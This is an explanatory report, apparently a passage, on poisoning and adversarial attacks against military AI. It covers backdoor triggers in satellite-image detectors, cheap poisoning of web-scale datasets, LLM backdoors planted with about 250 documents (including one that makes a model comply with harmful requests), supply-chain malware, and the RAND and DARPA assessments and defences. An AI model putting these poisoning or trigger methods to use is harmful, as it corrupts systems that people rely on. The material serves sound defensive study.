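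The classifier had partly learned the noise instead of the vehicles. If one supplier provided both the training and the test images, the army would measure an accuracy above 99 per cent and would not notice the problem until it used the model on real images. Setting some images aside for testing, the standard precaution, only helps if they come from a different source.

The same paper measures how much each part of the image matters to the classifier. With unaltered training data, the area where the vehicle stood mattered most. A high value in an empty corner could therefore be a sign of poisoned data, but a developer would have to look for it.

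### Staged behaviour

Adding noise to a dataset takes extensive access to its files, but an enemy might create a similar link between vehicle and background in the real world. The Belfer Center report noted that this needs no intrusion and called it a misinformation campaign updated for the age of AI.

An army could park its missile launchers beside the same distinctive shelters for two years while foreign satellites photograph them. If 270 of 300 training pictures of launchers include a shelter, a model may learn to treat the shelter as a sign of a launcher. When war approaches, the army could move the launchers into a forest and park lorries beside the shelters. The model might then miss the launchers and report the lorries as launchers.

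People can be conditioned in this way too. Egypt repeatedly held exercises and moved troops near the Suez Canal before its attack in October 1973, which helped to persuade Israeli analysts that the final build-up was another exercise. A model could misidentify an object in much the same way that the analysts misjudged Egypt's intentions.

Staging is slow and uncertain because the army must keep up the pretence whenever a satellite might pass, and it cannot know which pictures the other side will keep for training. Signals, other sensors or a single good photograph of a launcher in the forest could undo the work. No published experiment seems to have measured how much staging it would take to mislead a military detector. The radar results support the idea only indirectly, as does the earlier finding that MSTAR classifiers often relied on the background even when nobody had tampered with the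 training data.

Much of the Hornet drone's training video apparently shows Russian drivers, who presumably gave no thought to training software when they were filmed. Both sides now know how such models learn, so some later footage may have been staged to mislead them.

### Backdoors in aerial and satellite models

Brewer and colleagues ran the first backdoor tests on satellite images, according to the review *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022). They added a trigger to some of the training images, gave those images false labels and trained a standard classifier on the mixture. The attack seriously disrupted the classifier on two datasets, one of land use and one of road quality.

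The trigger was a white square 25 pixels across. In the land-use images, where a pixel covers about 30 centimetres, the square would be roughly 7.5 metres wide on the ground, about as long as a tank's hull. An army could paint such a square on a large roof, but an analyst checking the training images would probably notice it. The classifier also labelled whole scenes and did not have to find vehicles within them.

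The review also describes a method that hides the trigger by blending part of another picture into the image. This makes the poison much harder to notice, but the image that the model later analyses must contain the same faint pattern. Because the attacker can't paint this pattern on a roof, they would have to tamper with the imagery itself, both before training and during the operation.

*Adversarial attacks on object detection systems* (Buhrii, 2023) is closer to the military case. For this study from Lviv, Ukraine, the researchers built a dataset of armoured vehicles in satellite images, trained a YOLO detector on it and then used a known backdoor attack at several intensities. The study shows that a military version of the experiment is easy to set up with public tools, but the researchers owned the dataset and could poison it as they liked.

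A physical trigger also has to be recognisable in the camera's image. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) points out that earlier attacks on detectors ignored physical conditions that change the trigger's appearance, such as distance and light. A backdoor trigger can be a plain block of colour, which gives it an advantage over the printed patches that failed from higher up. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a 2-metre panel is too small to carry a computed pattern, but plain orange might be enough for a model trained to respond to it. However, an ordinary orange tarpaulin might also activate the backdoor by accident and expose it.

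More recent work suggests that adding poisoned images to a dataset may not be enough to plant a working backdoor. *BadDet+* (2026) re-examined backdoors meant to make a detector miss an object or give it the wrong label. Under realistic training and testing, the existing attacks failed in some cases, even when the researchers greatly increased the share of poisoned images. The researchers' more reliable method adds a term to the detector's loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, so an attacker would need control of the training process itself.

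For a closed military programme, this makes the contractor who trains the model a greater concern than an outsider who plants pictures. It also means that success rates from the older papers may be too high. geoLab, a research group at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, began its *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)* in 2019. The project describes satellite models as critical to national security and notes that people know relatively little about how easily an attacker could poison them.

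### What it costs to poison public data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an outsider could get false items into training data and what it would cost. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, because including the pictures would take too much storage or raise copyright problems. Anyone who trains on such a collection downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years after the list was compiled. If a website's owner lets its domain name lapse, a stranger can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses.

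The team found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 408 million pictures it lists. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such collections, the team bought six lapsed domain names for each of ten collections and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. It counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned.

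The team then tested the damage on its own copy of the dataset. It replaced 1,000 pictures, or about one in 400,000, without changing any captions, and trained a model that matches pictures with words. In 60 per cent of attempts, the model gave one chosen picture the false label the team wanted. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

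Each of these attacks targeted one picture. An army trying to hide its tanks would need the error to occur in future photographs, taken from unknown angles and distances. This is much harder, and the team did not test it.

An attacker can also poison text training data by editing Wikipedia. Its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train their models on copies of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes on fixed dates twice a month. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can predict when the copying process will reach a given article. A false sentence inserted just before then stays in the copy even if an editor soon deletes it from the live page.

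After the team's warning, six of the ten image collections adopted a check that compares each download with a digital fingerprint of the original picture. The check uses few resources and stops attacks that use lapsed domain names, but it also rejects pictures that a website has only resized.

The $60 figure does not apply to an army's private archive, which has no lapsed web addresses to buy. The experiment matters to armies mainly because their developers may start with a model that someone else trained on public pictures. Their system would then inherit any flaws the poisoned pictures had caused, at least until further training on clean military images removed them.

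### About 250 documents

Language models that summarise reports learn from far more text than anyone could check. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of that text, perhaps 0.1 per cent, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

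The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The team wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

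To measure gibberish, the team used perplexity, which is high when each word is hard to predict from those before it:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Big)$$

Here N is the number of words or word fragments, and $p_i$ is the probability of the i-th, given the preceding text. If every fragment had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. The team considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

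With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack did not work. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training data. This result is plausible because, as the orange squares show, extra text that never contains the trigger does little to contradict the poisoned documents.

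The pattern also held for other behaviours. In one test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team poisoned the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model how to respond, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples in that stage from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed.

This does not show that an enemy could corrupt an intelligence service the same way. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger. The largest model they tested was small by the standards of leading systems. Gibberish is also easy to notice. An enemy would prefer a subtler backdoor, such as one that makes the model leave out a certain brigade whenever a code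 word appears in a report, and nobody yet knows how many documents that would take.

An enemy would have less trouble delivering the trigger in intelligence work than in most settings. Even without access to an analyst's computer, it can put a code word in its own radio messages or press releases and wait for the analyst's software to process them.

Volume alone offers little protection to an agency that trains on a huge mixed collection. But in a small classified collection of 2,000 documents, 250 poisoned ones would make up one in eight, and staff could read the whole set. To plant them, an enemy would also need an insider, a supplier or a cache of documents that it allowed the agency to capture. Souly and colleagues say an attacker might infiltrate the outside contractors who often prepare data for the later stage of training, but they add that researchers have studied this route much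 less than the public web.

### Suppliers and ready-made models

An enemy with access to a supplier may not need to poison data. The Belfer Center report noted that a finished model is a computer file, which an intruder can alter or replace. Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, also argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that once an attacker is inside a network, ordinary hacking is often a more practical way to disrupt an AI system than the mathematical attacks in academic papers.

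In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, and similar ones were still turning up a year later. The model files used a format that can run hidden code when opened. In late 2022, an attacker uploaded a fake software package with the same name as a real component of PyTorch, a common tool for building AI models. Some users' computers installed the fake package automatically, and it copied their user names and private files.

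Both cases involved conventional malware. They show that malicious files can pass through the channels AI developers rely on, but not that anyone has used those channels to change what a military detector recognises.

Smith and Ingram also discuss a weakness that could matter for small drones. A model trained on large computers often has to be compressed to fit on a cheap drone, for example by storing each internal number in 8 bits instead of 32. Academic researchers have built detectors in which this rounding activates the hidden behaviour, so the full-size model works normally in the laboratory and the fault appears only in the compressed version used on the drone. An army can guard against this by testing the compressed model, which it should do anyway because compression can reduce accuracy.

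### Poisoning compared with disguising the target

An enemy who could either poison a model or disguise a vehicle would want to know which takes less effort. Strom's thesis is a rare attempt to compare the two directly. It uses artificial data, consisting of two clusters of points on a plane, and a simple classifier that separates them with a straight line. Strom chose one point and calculated how far he would have to move it to get it on the wrong side of the line, which is a simple adversarial example. For the poisoning attack, he calculated how far he would have to move a single training point to shift the line past the chosen point.

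Over 10,000 trials, the poisoning change was on average 164.9 times as large. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy much more, to an average of 77.5 per cent of its previous level. A model that had been right 90 per cent of the time would be right about 70 per cent of the time, a drop that any routine test would reveal.

A little geometry explains most of the ratio. In the simplest case, the line runs midway between the centres of the two clusters. If a cluster has n training points, moving one of them by a distance d moves the cluster's centre by d/n and the line by half as much. To shift the line by a distance δ, the attacker therefore needs

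$$d=2n\delta$$

With 100 points in each cluster, and ignoring changes in the line's slope, the poisoned point has to move 200 times as far as the disguised one. The ratio depends mostly on the amount of training data and on the rule that the attacker may change only one item, so 164.9 is not a constant that applies to real detectors. Strom's poisoning method also worked much less reliably on a second type of classifier.

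The comparison leaves out backdoors, which need many poisoned items but preserve the model's normal accuracy. It also measures effort as distance on a graph, but altering a file may be easier than repainting a tank battalion, even if the change to the file is mathematically larger.

Strom mentions in passing that an attacker who knew only the general distribution of the training data did considerably worse than one who had the data itself. This may be the most useful result for closed data. Secrecy helped more here than in the toy experiment by Zhang and colleagues at RAND, but neither test resembles a military system closely enough to settle how much it helps in practice.

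### False material found at the time of a question

A language model can repeat a falsehood that it learned in training or one that it has just found in a search, and the answers may look the same. Blocking the source can fix a falsehood from a search the same day, but when the falsehood came from training, the developers first have to work out what went wrong and may then have to retrain the model.

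The Pravda network is the best-known case in which people have confused the two. Its websites republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages but attract few human readers, so some observers suspected that it was aimed mainly at AI. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported testing ten leading chatbots with false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Some of NewsGuard's questions took the false claim for granted or asked for an article based on it, so ordinary users would probably have encountered the claims less often.

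Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In their test of four chatbots, 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and about 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claims were disputed. The team concluded that the chatbots mostly referred to these sites when reliable ones had published little on the subject.

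The two results are compatible, because a test focused on the network's own claims will find more of them than one with a wider range of questions. Neither result shows that the network has poisoned anyone's training data. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page has most likely just found it in a search. The articles may have entered training sets as well, but testing that would require asking the same questions with search switched off and comparing models trained with and without the articles. Both studies tested chatbots from 2025, which their makers have since replaced.

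An intelligence agency's system may search a closed archive to which outsiders cannot publish directly, but the agency can still bring in false reports when it collects foreign news and social media. If twenty websites copy one invented report of a troop movement and the system's summary lists them as twenty sources, the analyst may take this for strong confirmation. Redundant sensors have the same weakness when their errors are not independent.

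False satellite images can enter at the same point. In November 2014 Russia's Channel One broadcast what it presented as a satellite photograph of a fighter jet attacking Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which had been shot down over eastern Ukraine that July. Open-source investigators soon matched parts of the ground in the image to older satellite pictures publicly available online. The forgery, which took no AI to make or expose, reached a large television audience but was too crude to fool experts.

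Image generators have made plausible fake images much easier to produce. An agency that receives pictures directly from its own satellite has a strong defence, because it knows where the file came from and can photograph the place again. A newspaper or small agency that finds a picture on social media lacks that defence. A false image could mislead the people who see it, and could do further harm if it later enters a training set as a genuine example.

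### Whether anyone has poisoned a military model

No armed force appears to have publicly confirmed that an enemy poisoned one of its AI models. The evidence for the threat comes from laboratory experiments, official warnings and successful attacks on ordinary software suppliers.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no one has poisoned a military's data. An army that discovered a backdoor would have good reason to keep quiet, to protect its reputation and to avoid telling the enemy which attack had failed. The attacker would keep quiet too. Many cases might also go unnoticed, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears and a targeted error looks like an ordinary mistake.

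The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no such attack has taken place. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that one has, and that the public would learn of only 5 per cent of such attacks. After hearing of none, they should lower their estimate from 20 per cent to about 19.2 per cent. Someone who starts at 2 per cent should lower theirs to about 1.9 per cent.

A search can miss poisoned data even in a public dataset. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domain names to poison image datasets. In one dataset they found a single suspicious site, which belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they found no malicious case, but about 175 million images on 4.1 million sites had changed since the dataset's release. The team inspected a few thousand of those sites, including the 700 with the most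 changes. An attacker who had replaced 1,000 images across a few hundred inconspicuous sites could easily have escaped notice.

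## Official assessments and defences

No adversarial attack on a military AI system has been confirmed, so official advisers have had to judge the danger from experiments and reasoning. In December 2022, Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US defence systems than academic research implies.

### RAND's verdict and its reasons

RAND gave three reasons to doubt that adversarial camouflage is practical for armies. The attacker needs to know a lot about the model and its training data. A pattern has to be enormous to work at the distance of a surveillance aircraft. And an army can often hide things more cheaply and effectively with methods that don't require computing a pattern.

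The argument that attackers would know too little about the model is the weakest, because in RAND's own toy experiment an attacker who knew almost nothing did nearly as much damage as one who knew everything. Zhang and colleagues accept that an enemy can design an effective attack without access to the model, but they expect the enemy to struggle to build a good enough substitute for a military model.

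Size matters more, as the Jeep trial showed. But this argument depends on range. An attack drone searching along a road comes much closer than the surveillance aircraft RAND had in mind, so a much smaller pattern might confuse it.

An enemy with cheaper ways to hide might not bother with computed patterns, but the detector is no less vulnerable, since a net can also hide a truck. RAND's conclusion is therefore about the extra danger that adversarial attacks add to ordinary camouflage. An army could accept that conclusion and still have a detector that misses many targets.

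Zhang and colleagues also doubted some published success rates. They reproduced many academic attacks but could not reproduce others, which they did not name, and they suspected that some papers had reported only their best examples.

### What RAND left out

The study covered hiding but not deception, in which an enemy uses decoys or patterns to make the software report targets that aren't there. Zhang and colleagues left deception out because they lacked time and resources and their sponsor preferred to omit it.

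Deception can also hide real targets among false ones. Suppose analysts can check 500 detections a day, and the software normally sends them 500, of which 50 are real. If the enemy adds 4,500 false detections and the analysts choose at random, they will check one in ten and see about 5 of the 50 real targets. According to Smith and Ingram, an attacker who has broken into the network may aim to flood a system with false positives or slow it down.

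Large numbers of false detections are easy to notice, and each one gives the defender an example for retraining its model, as RAND points out. This deception would probably work best if used briefly, for instance in the hours before an attack.

RAND also tested few models. Its three detectors for aerial images all had the same basic design, and it took its patch method from a 2019 paper. Later digital tests fooled newer detectors as well, so the age of RAND's models gives little reason to doubt its verdict. Its narrow choice of scenes and cameras is a bigger limitation.

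### Assessments that rate the danger higher

The National Academies' 2023 study for the US Air Force has a graver tone than RAND's, but the two agree that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with normal protections. The National Academies added that an attacker may develop a pattern on a model it can access and then use the pattern against one it can't, which weakens this finding.

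They were more worried than RAND about what an enemy can do without any access, such as using camouflage to mislead a working model or spoil the training data for the next one. They called backdoors "particularly insidious". They also expected attacks on AI to develop as cyberattacks did in the early 2000s, with new methods appearing quickly before defenders settled on general remedies.

The studies differ partly because they had different purposes. RAND asked whether an enemy could hide a vehicle this way in practice. The National Academies were advising the people who test Air Force systems, who have good reason to include attacks that may never happen. The Academies' chapter on these risks reports no experiments of its own, so it does little to overturn RAND's results on patches. It is more useful as a reminder that patches are only one possible attack.

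DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced-research agency, takes a third position. The web page for its current programme, *SABER*, describes the operational risks as largely unknown because nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. RAND's low estimate did not come from tests on deployed military systems either, so DARPA's uncertainty seems the more accurate description of the evidence, although DARPA is funding research on the problem and has an interest in describing it as open.

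Smith and Ingram (2025) agree with RAND that attacks developed in academic research may fail in real situations. They cite RAND's report for this claim, so their paper does not independently confirm it.

The Dutch, British and Chinese experiments described earlier give each side some support, but they come from research papers rather than government assessments of military risk.

### GARD, 2019 to 2024

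DARPA launched its first large programme on the problem, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in 2019. DARPA (2019) said that existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. GARD was meant to find out why models are vulnerable and to produce defences that work against broad categories of attack. Intel, which led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described that team's work as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

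The products listed in DARPA's *GARD* are mostly tools for testing defences. Armory is a virtual testbed that runs a defence against known attacks. According to DARPA (2021), researchers can alter the scenario to see whether the defence still works. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library of attacks and defences that existed before GARD, and the programme developed it further. APRICOT is a dataset for studying how well physical patches work against detectors. Google Research contributed self-study material with sample defences, each based on a common approach. In March 2024 DARPA handed defensive tools from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

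Shared tests are valuable because someone testing their own defence can easily choose attacks that it survives. GARD set out to find a general defence, but four years after the programme began, the National Academies still found that defences built for known attacks did not work against new ones.

### SABER, from 2025

DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), concentrates on attack. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced a single 24-month phase to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy to expose weaknesses. The Pentagon already had a formal reason to want such a team, because a January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires testing in realistic conditions that include possible enemy action.

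Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the SABER programme, set out two exercises in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a presentation to possible contractors. The first planned exercise uses a self-driving ground vehicle, which the red team would try to slow down by interfering with its perception. The second uses a drone that can continue a reconnaissance or strike mission after jamming has cut it off from its pilot. The red team may combine physical objects, adversarial AI, hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the attack causes the AI to make an error. Simply jamming the vehicle's radio or crashing its computer doesn't count.

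Bastian scores the red team with the formula

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C},\qquad P=\frac{N}{B}$$

Here B is the system's normal performance and N its performance under attack, so P is the share of normal performance that remains. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to 1. A higher R means a more effective red team. Each exercise has four experiments over nine months. The first sets a baseline for R, and the targets for the next three are 10, 20 and 40 per cent above it.

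If a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and the attack cuts this to 10, P is 0.5. With T at 0.6, C at 0.4 and equal weights, R is 2, which makes the final target 2.8. The red team could reach that target without slowing the vehicle further, by lowering the sum of T and C from 1.0 to about 0.57. A rising score would therefore mean that attacks were becoming more practical, but not necessarily more damaging.

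The exercises should fill some of the gaps in RAND's work, because they use complete systems in the field. But they will favour the attacker, because the teams that own the vehicles give the red team access to them. Neither exercise involves a satellite or a missile seeker, though results from a strike drone would be relevant to other small guided weapons.

Money began to reach contractors in 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official award notice, lists a $3,888,370 award to BAE Systems dated 1 February. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. The two awards total about $7.9 million, but the programme's full budget may be much larger. DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER results. If the programme's 24 months began with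 the BAE award, it will run until early 2028.

### Defences that change the model

To run a separate model at each image scale, as RAND recommends, the defender has to collect training images for several models and have the computing power to run them all, which is easier in a data centre than on a cheap drone. More models also produce more false alarms. For a defender who lacks the resources for this, RAND suggests a single model that recognises targets at the smallest possible size. The enemy would then need a very large pattern, and the sensor could stay farther away.

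Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data. For each image x with the correct label y, the computer searches for the alteration δ that most increases the model's error L, and then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that error:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The set Δ contains the alterations the defender prepares for, such as patches up to a certain size. If each search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. A model trained this way may still fail against new attacks outside Δ, a weakness the National Academies describe. They also report that accuracy on ordinary images often falls as robustness rises, and that researchers don't understand this trade-off well even on standard test datasets. Too much adversarial training could even help an enemy work out which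 attacks the defender prepared for, if the enemy can query the finished model.

Retraining against one known pattern is much easier, and RAND calls it "often trivial".

Certified robustness guarantees that no attack within a set limit can change a classifier's answer for a given image, rather than testing the classifier against a list of known attacks. In one method, the classifier processes narrow vertical strips of the image separately, and each strip votes for a label. Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide and there are 224 strips, each 19 pixels wide. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. If "tank" has 150 votes and "lorry" has 40, switching 50 votes from tank to lorry would still leave tank ahead by 100 to 90, so no patch of that width could change the answer. If the vote were 130 to 60, switching 50 votes would put lorry ahead, so there would be no guarantee.

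Such methods have usually been slow and less accurate on ordinary images, although the National Academies cite newer work with transformers that reduces both problems. The guarantee covers a classifier and a patch of limited size. It would be of little use against a truck painted all over, because no strip of the image would show the truck without paint.

### Looking for the patch

A defender can also train a second detector to look for patches. Van Etten's worked well on familiar designs but could miss unfamiliar ones. False alarms are also a problem because patches are rare. If 100 of 100,000 vehicles carry a patch, a detector that finds 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of ordinary vehicles will raise 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones. That many false alerts may be acceptable if each one just sends a picture to an analyst, but not if it makes a weapon fire.

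### Secrecy and spare models

RAND advises the Pentagon to protect its training data and model parameters first, because each piece of information an enemy lacks makes it spend more on an attack. RAND acknowledges that the benefit was small in its own simplified test and that secrecy has drawbacks.

The National Academies recommend that the Air Force extend "zero trust" to all its AI systems, which would require every user, device and program to prove its identity and permission each time it requests access. In 2023 the Pentagon was applying zero trust only to its general computer networks. Keeping training data on a separate network limits the damage from a break-in but slows the updates a model needs when conditions at the front change.

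The National Academies suggest that authenticating sensors would largely deal with attacks on deployed systems too. That seems too optimistic for camouflage. Authentication can prove that an image came from the right camera and that nobody altered it on the way, but an image of a truck with a pattern on its roof would pass both checks.

If an enemy steals a model, the defender can switch to a spare. The National Academies suggest considering such "battle reserve" models, and RAND tested the idea on its toy classifier. To keep the spares different, the team split the training images into three parts and trained a model on each, which made every model weaker.

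| Model in use | What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One model, all the images | The model itself | 8% |
| One model, all the images | Neither model nor data | 18% |
| One of three, a third of the images each | Neither model nor data | 10–12% |

Switching to a spare after a theft would raise accuracy by only 2 to 4 percentage points, but the defender loses 6 to 8 points in the more common case where nothing has been stolen. Random guessing would score 10 per cent on this test, so even the improvement is almost useless.

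Training every spare on all the images would avoid the loss, but the spares would then resemble the stolen model. An enemy could probably attack them almost as well as the original, because in RAND's knowledge experiment the training data and design were nearly as useful to the attacker as the model itself. Zhang and colleagues conclude that spares may be worth having only when theft is very likely. A military programme with far more data might lose less by splitting it, but this would need a separate test.

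RAND also tried scrambling the pixels of each image in a secret order before the model processed it. This made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model, but it also cut the model's accuracy by 20 per cent. Image models recognise edges and textures from neighbouring pixels, which scrambling separates.

### Why noticing an attack takes longest

RAND assumes that some attacks will succeed whatever the defender does, so the speed of the response matters. It compares this to the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar. The side that did better was quick to recognise when a device had stopped working, withdraw it and issue a replacement.

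Zhang and colleagues divide the response to an attack on AI into three stages. The first is noticing the attack, which takes a "highly variable" amount of time that depends on luck, how often people spot-check, and statistical warnings. Developing a software fix or a new procedure then takes days to weeks. Distributing the software takes hours, but training people in a new procedure takes weeks.

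A pattern that hides a vehicle leaves nothing for anyone to react to. A false detection appears on an analyst's screen, but a missed vehicle looks the same as an empty field. Suppose the software finds nothing in N images a day, m of those images actually show the hidden vehicle, and analysts check k of the N at random. The average number of days before someone sees the vehicle is about

$$D\approx\frac{N}{km}$$

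If 100,000 images are labelled "empty" but 20 of them show the vehicle, analysts who spot-check 100 a day will take about 50 days to find it. If the fix then takes two weeks, halving that time saves one week, while doubling the number of spot checks saves 25 days. If analysts review only positive detections, as in RAND's own scenario, they make no spot checks and so never find the vehicle through them.

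Even then, the analyst has to realise that the enemy caused the miss. If the detector normally overlooks one vehicle in ten, a single miss looks like an ordinary error. Statistics can help when the enemy hides many vehicles at once. Suppose the software usually finds 40 missile launchers a day, with random variation of about 6 either way, and a new pattern hides a quarter of them. A count of 30 could easily be chance. Over four days the total would fall from about 160 to 120, roughly three times the normal variation for a four-day total, which is enough to justify an investigation. But the enemy might have moved ten launchers indoors instead, and hiding one especially valuable vehicle would hardly change the count.

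Disagreement between sensors can shorten the delay. RAND also recommends support teams who watch for unusual patterns of failure, though these teams cost money even when there is no attack. The National Academies add that researchers don't yet understand well how attacks affect people and AI working together, so it is unclear how much an analyst who has learned to trust the software would catch.

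Once the defender notices a pattern, retraining the detector makes it almost useless, and RAND doubts that anyone would keep repainting a huge pattern that worked for only a few days. An enemy with a good pattern therefore has reason to save it until a few weeks of concealment could be decisive, such as at the start of an offensive. But the enemy will not have tested a saved pattern against the real detector, and the defender may have replaced the model for unrelated reasons before the pattern is used.
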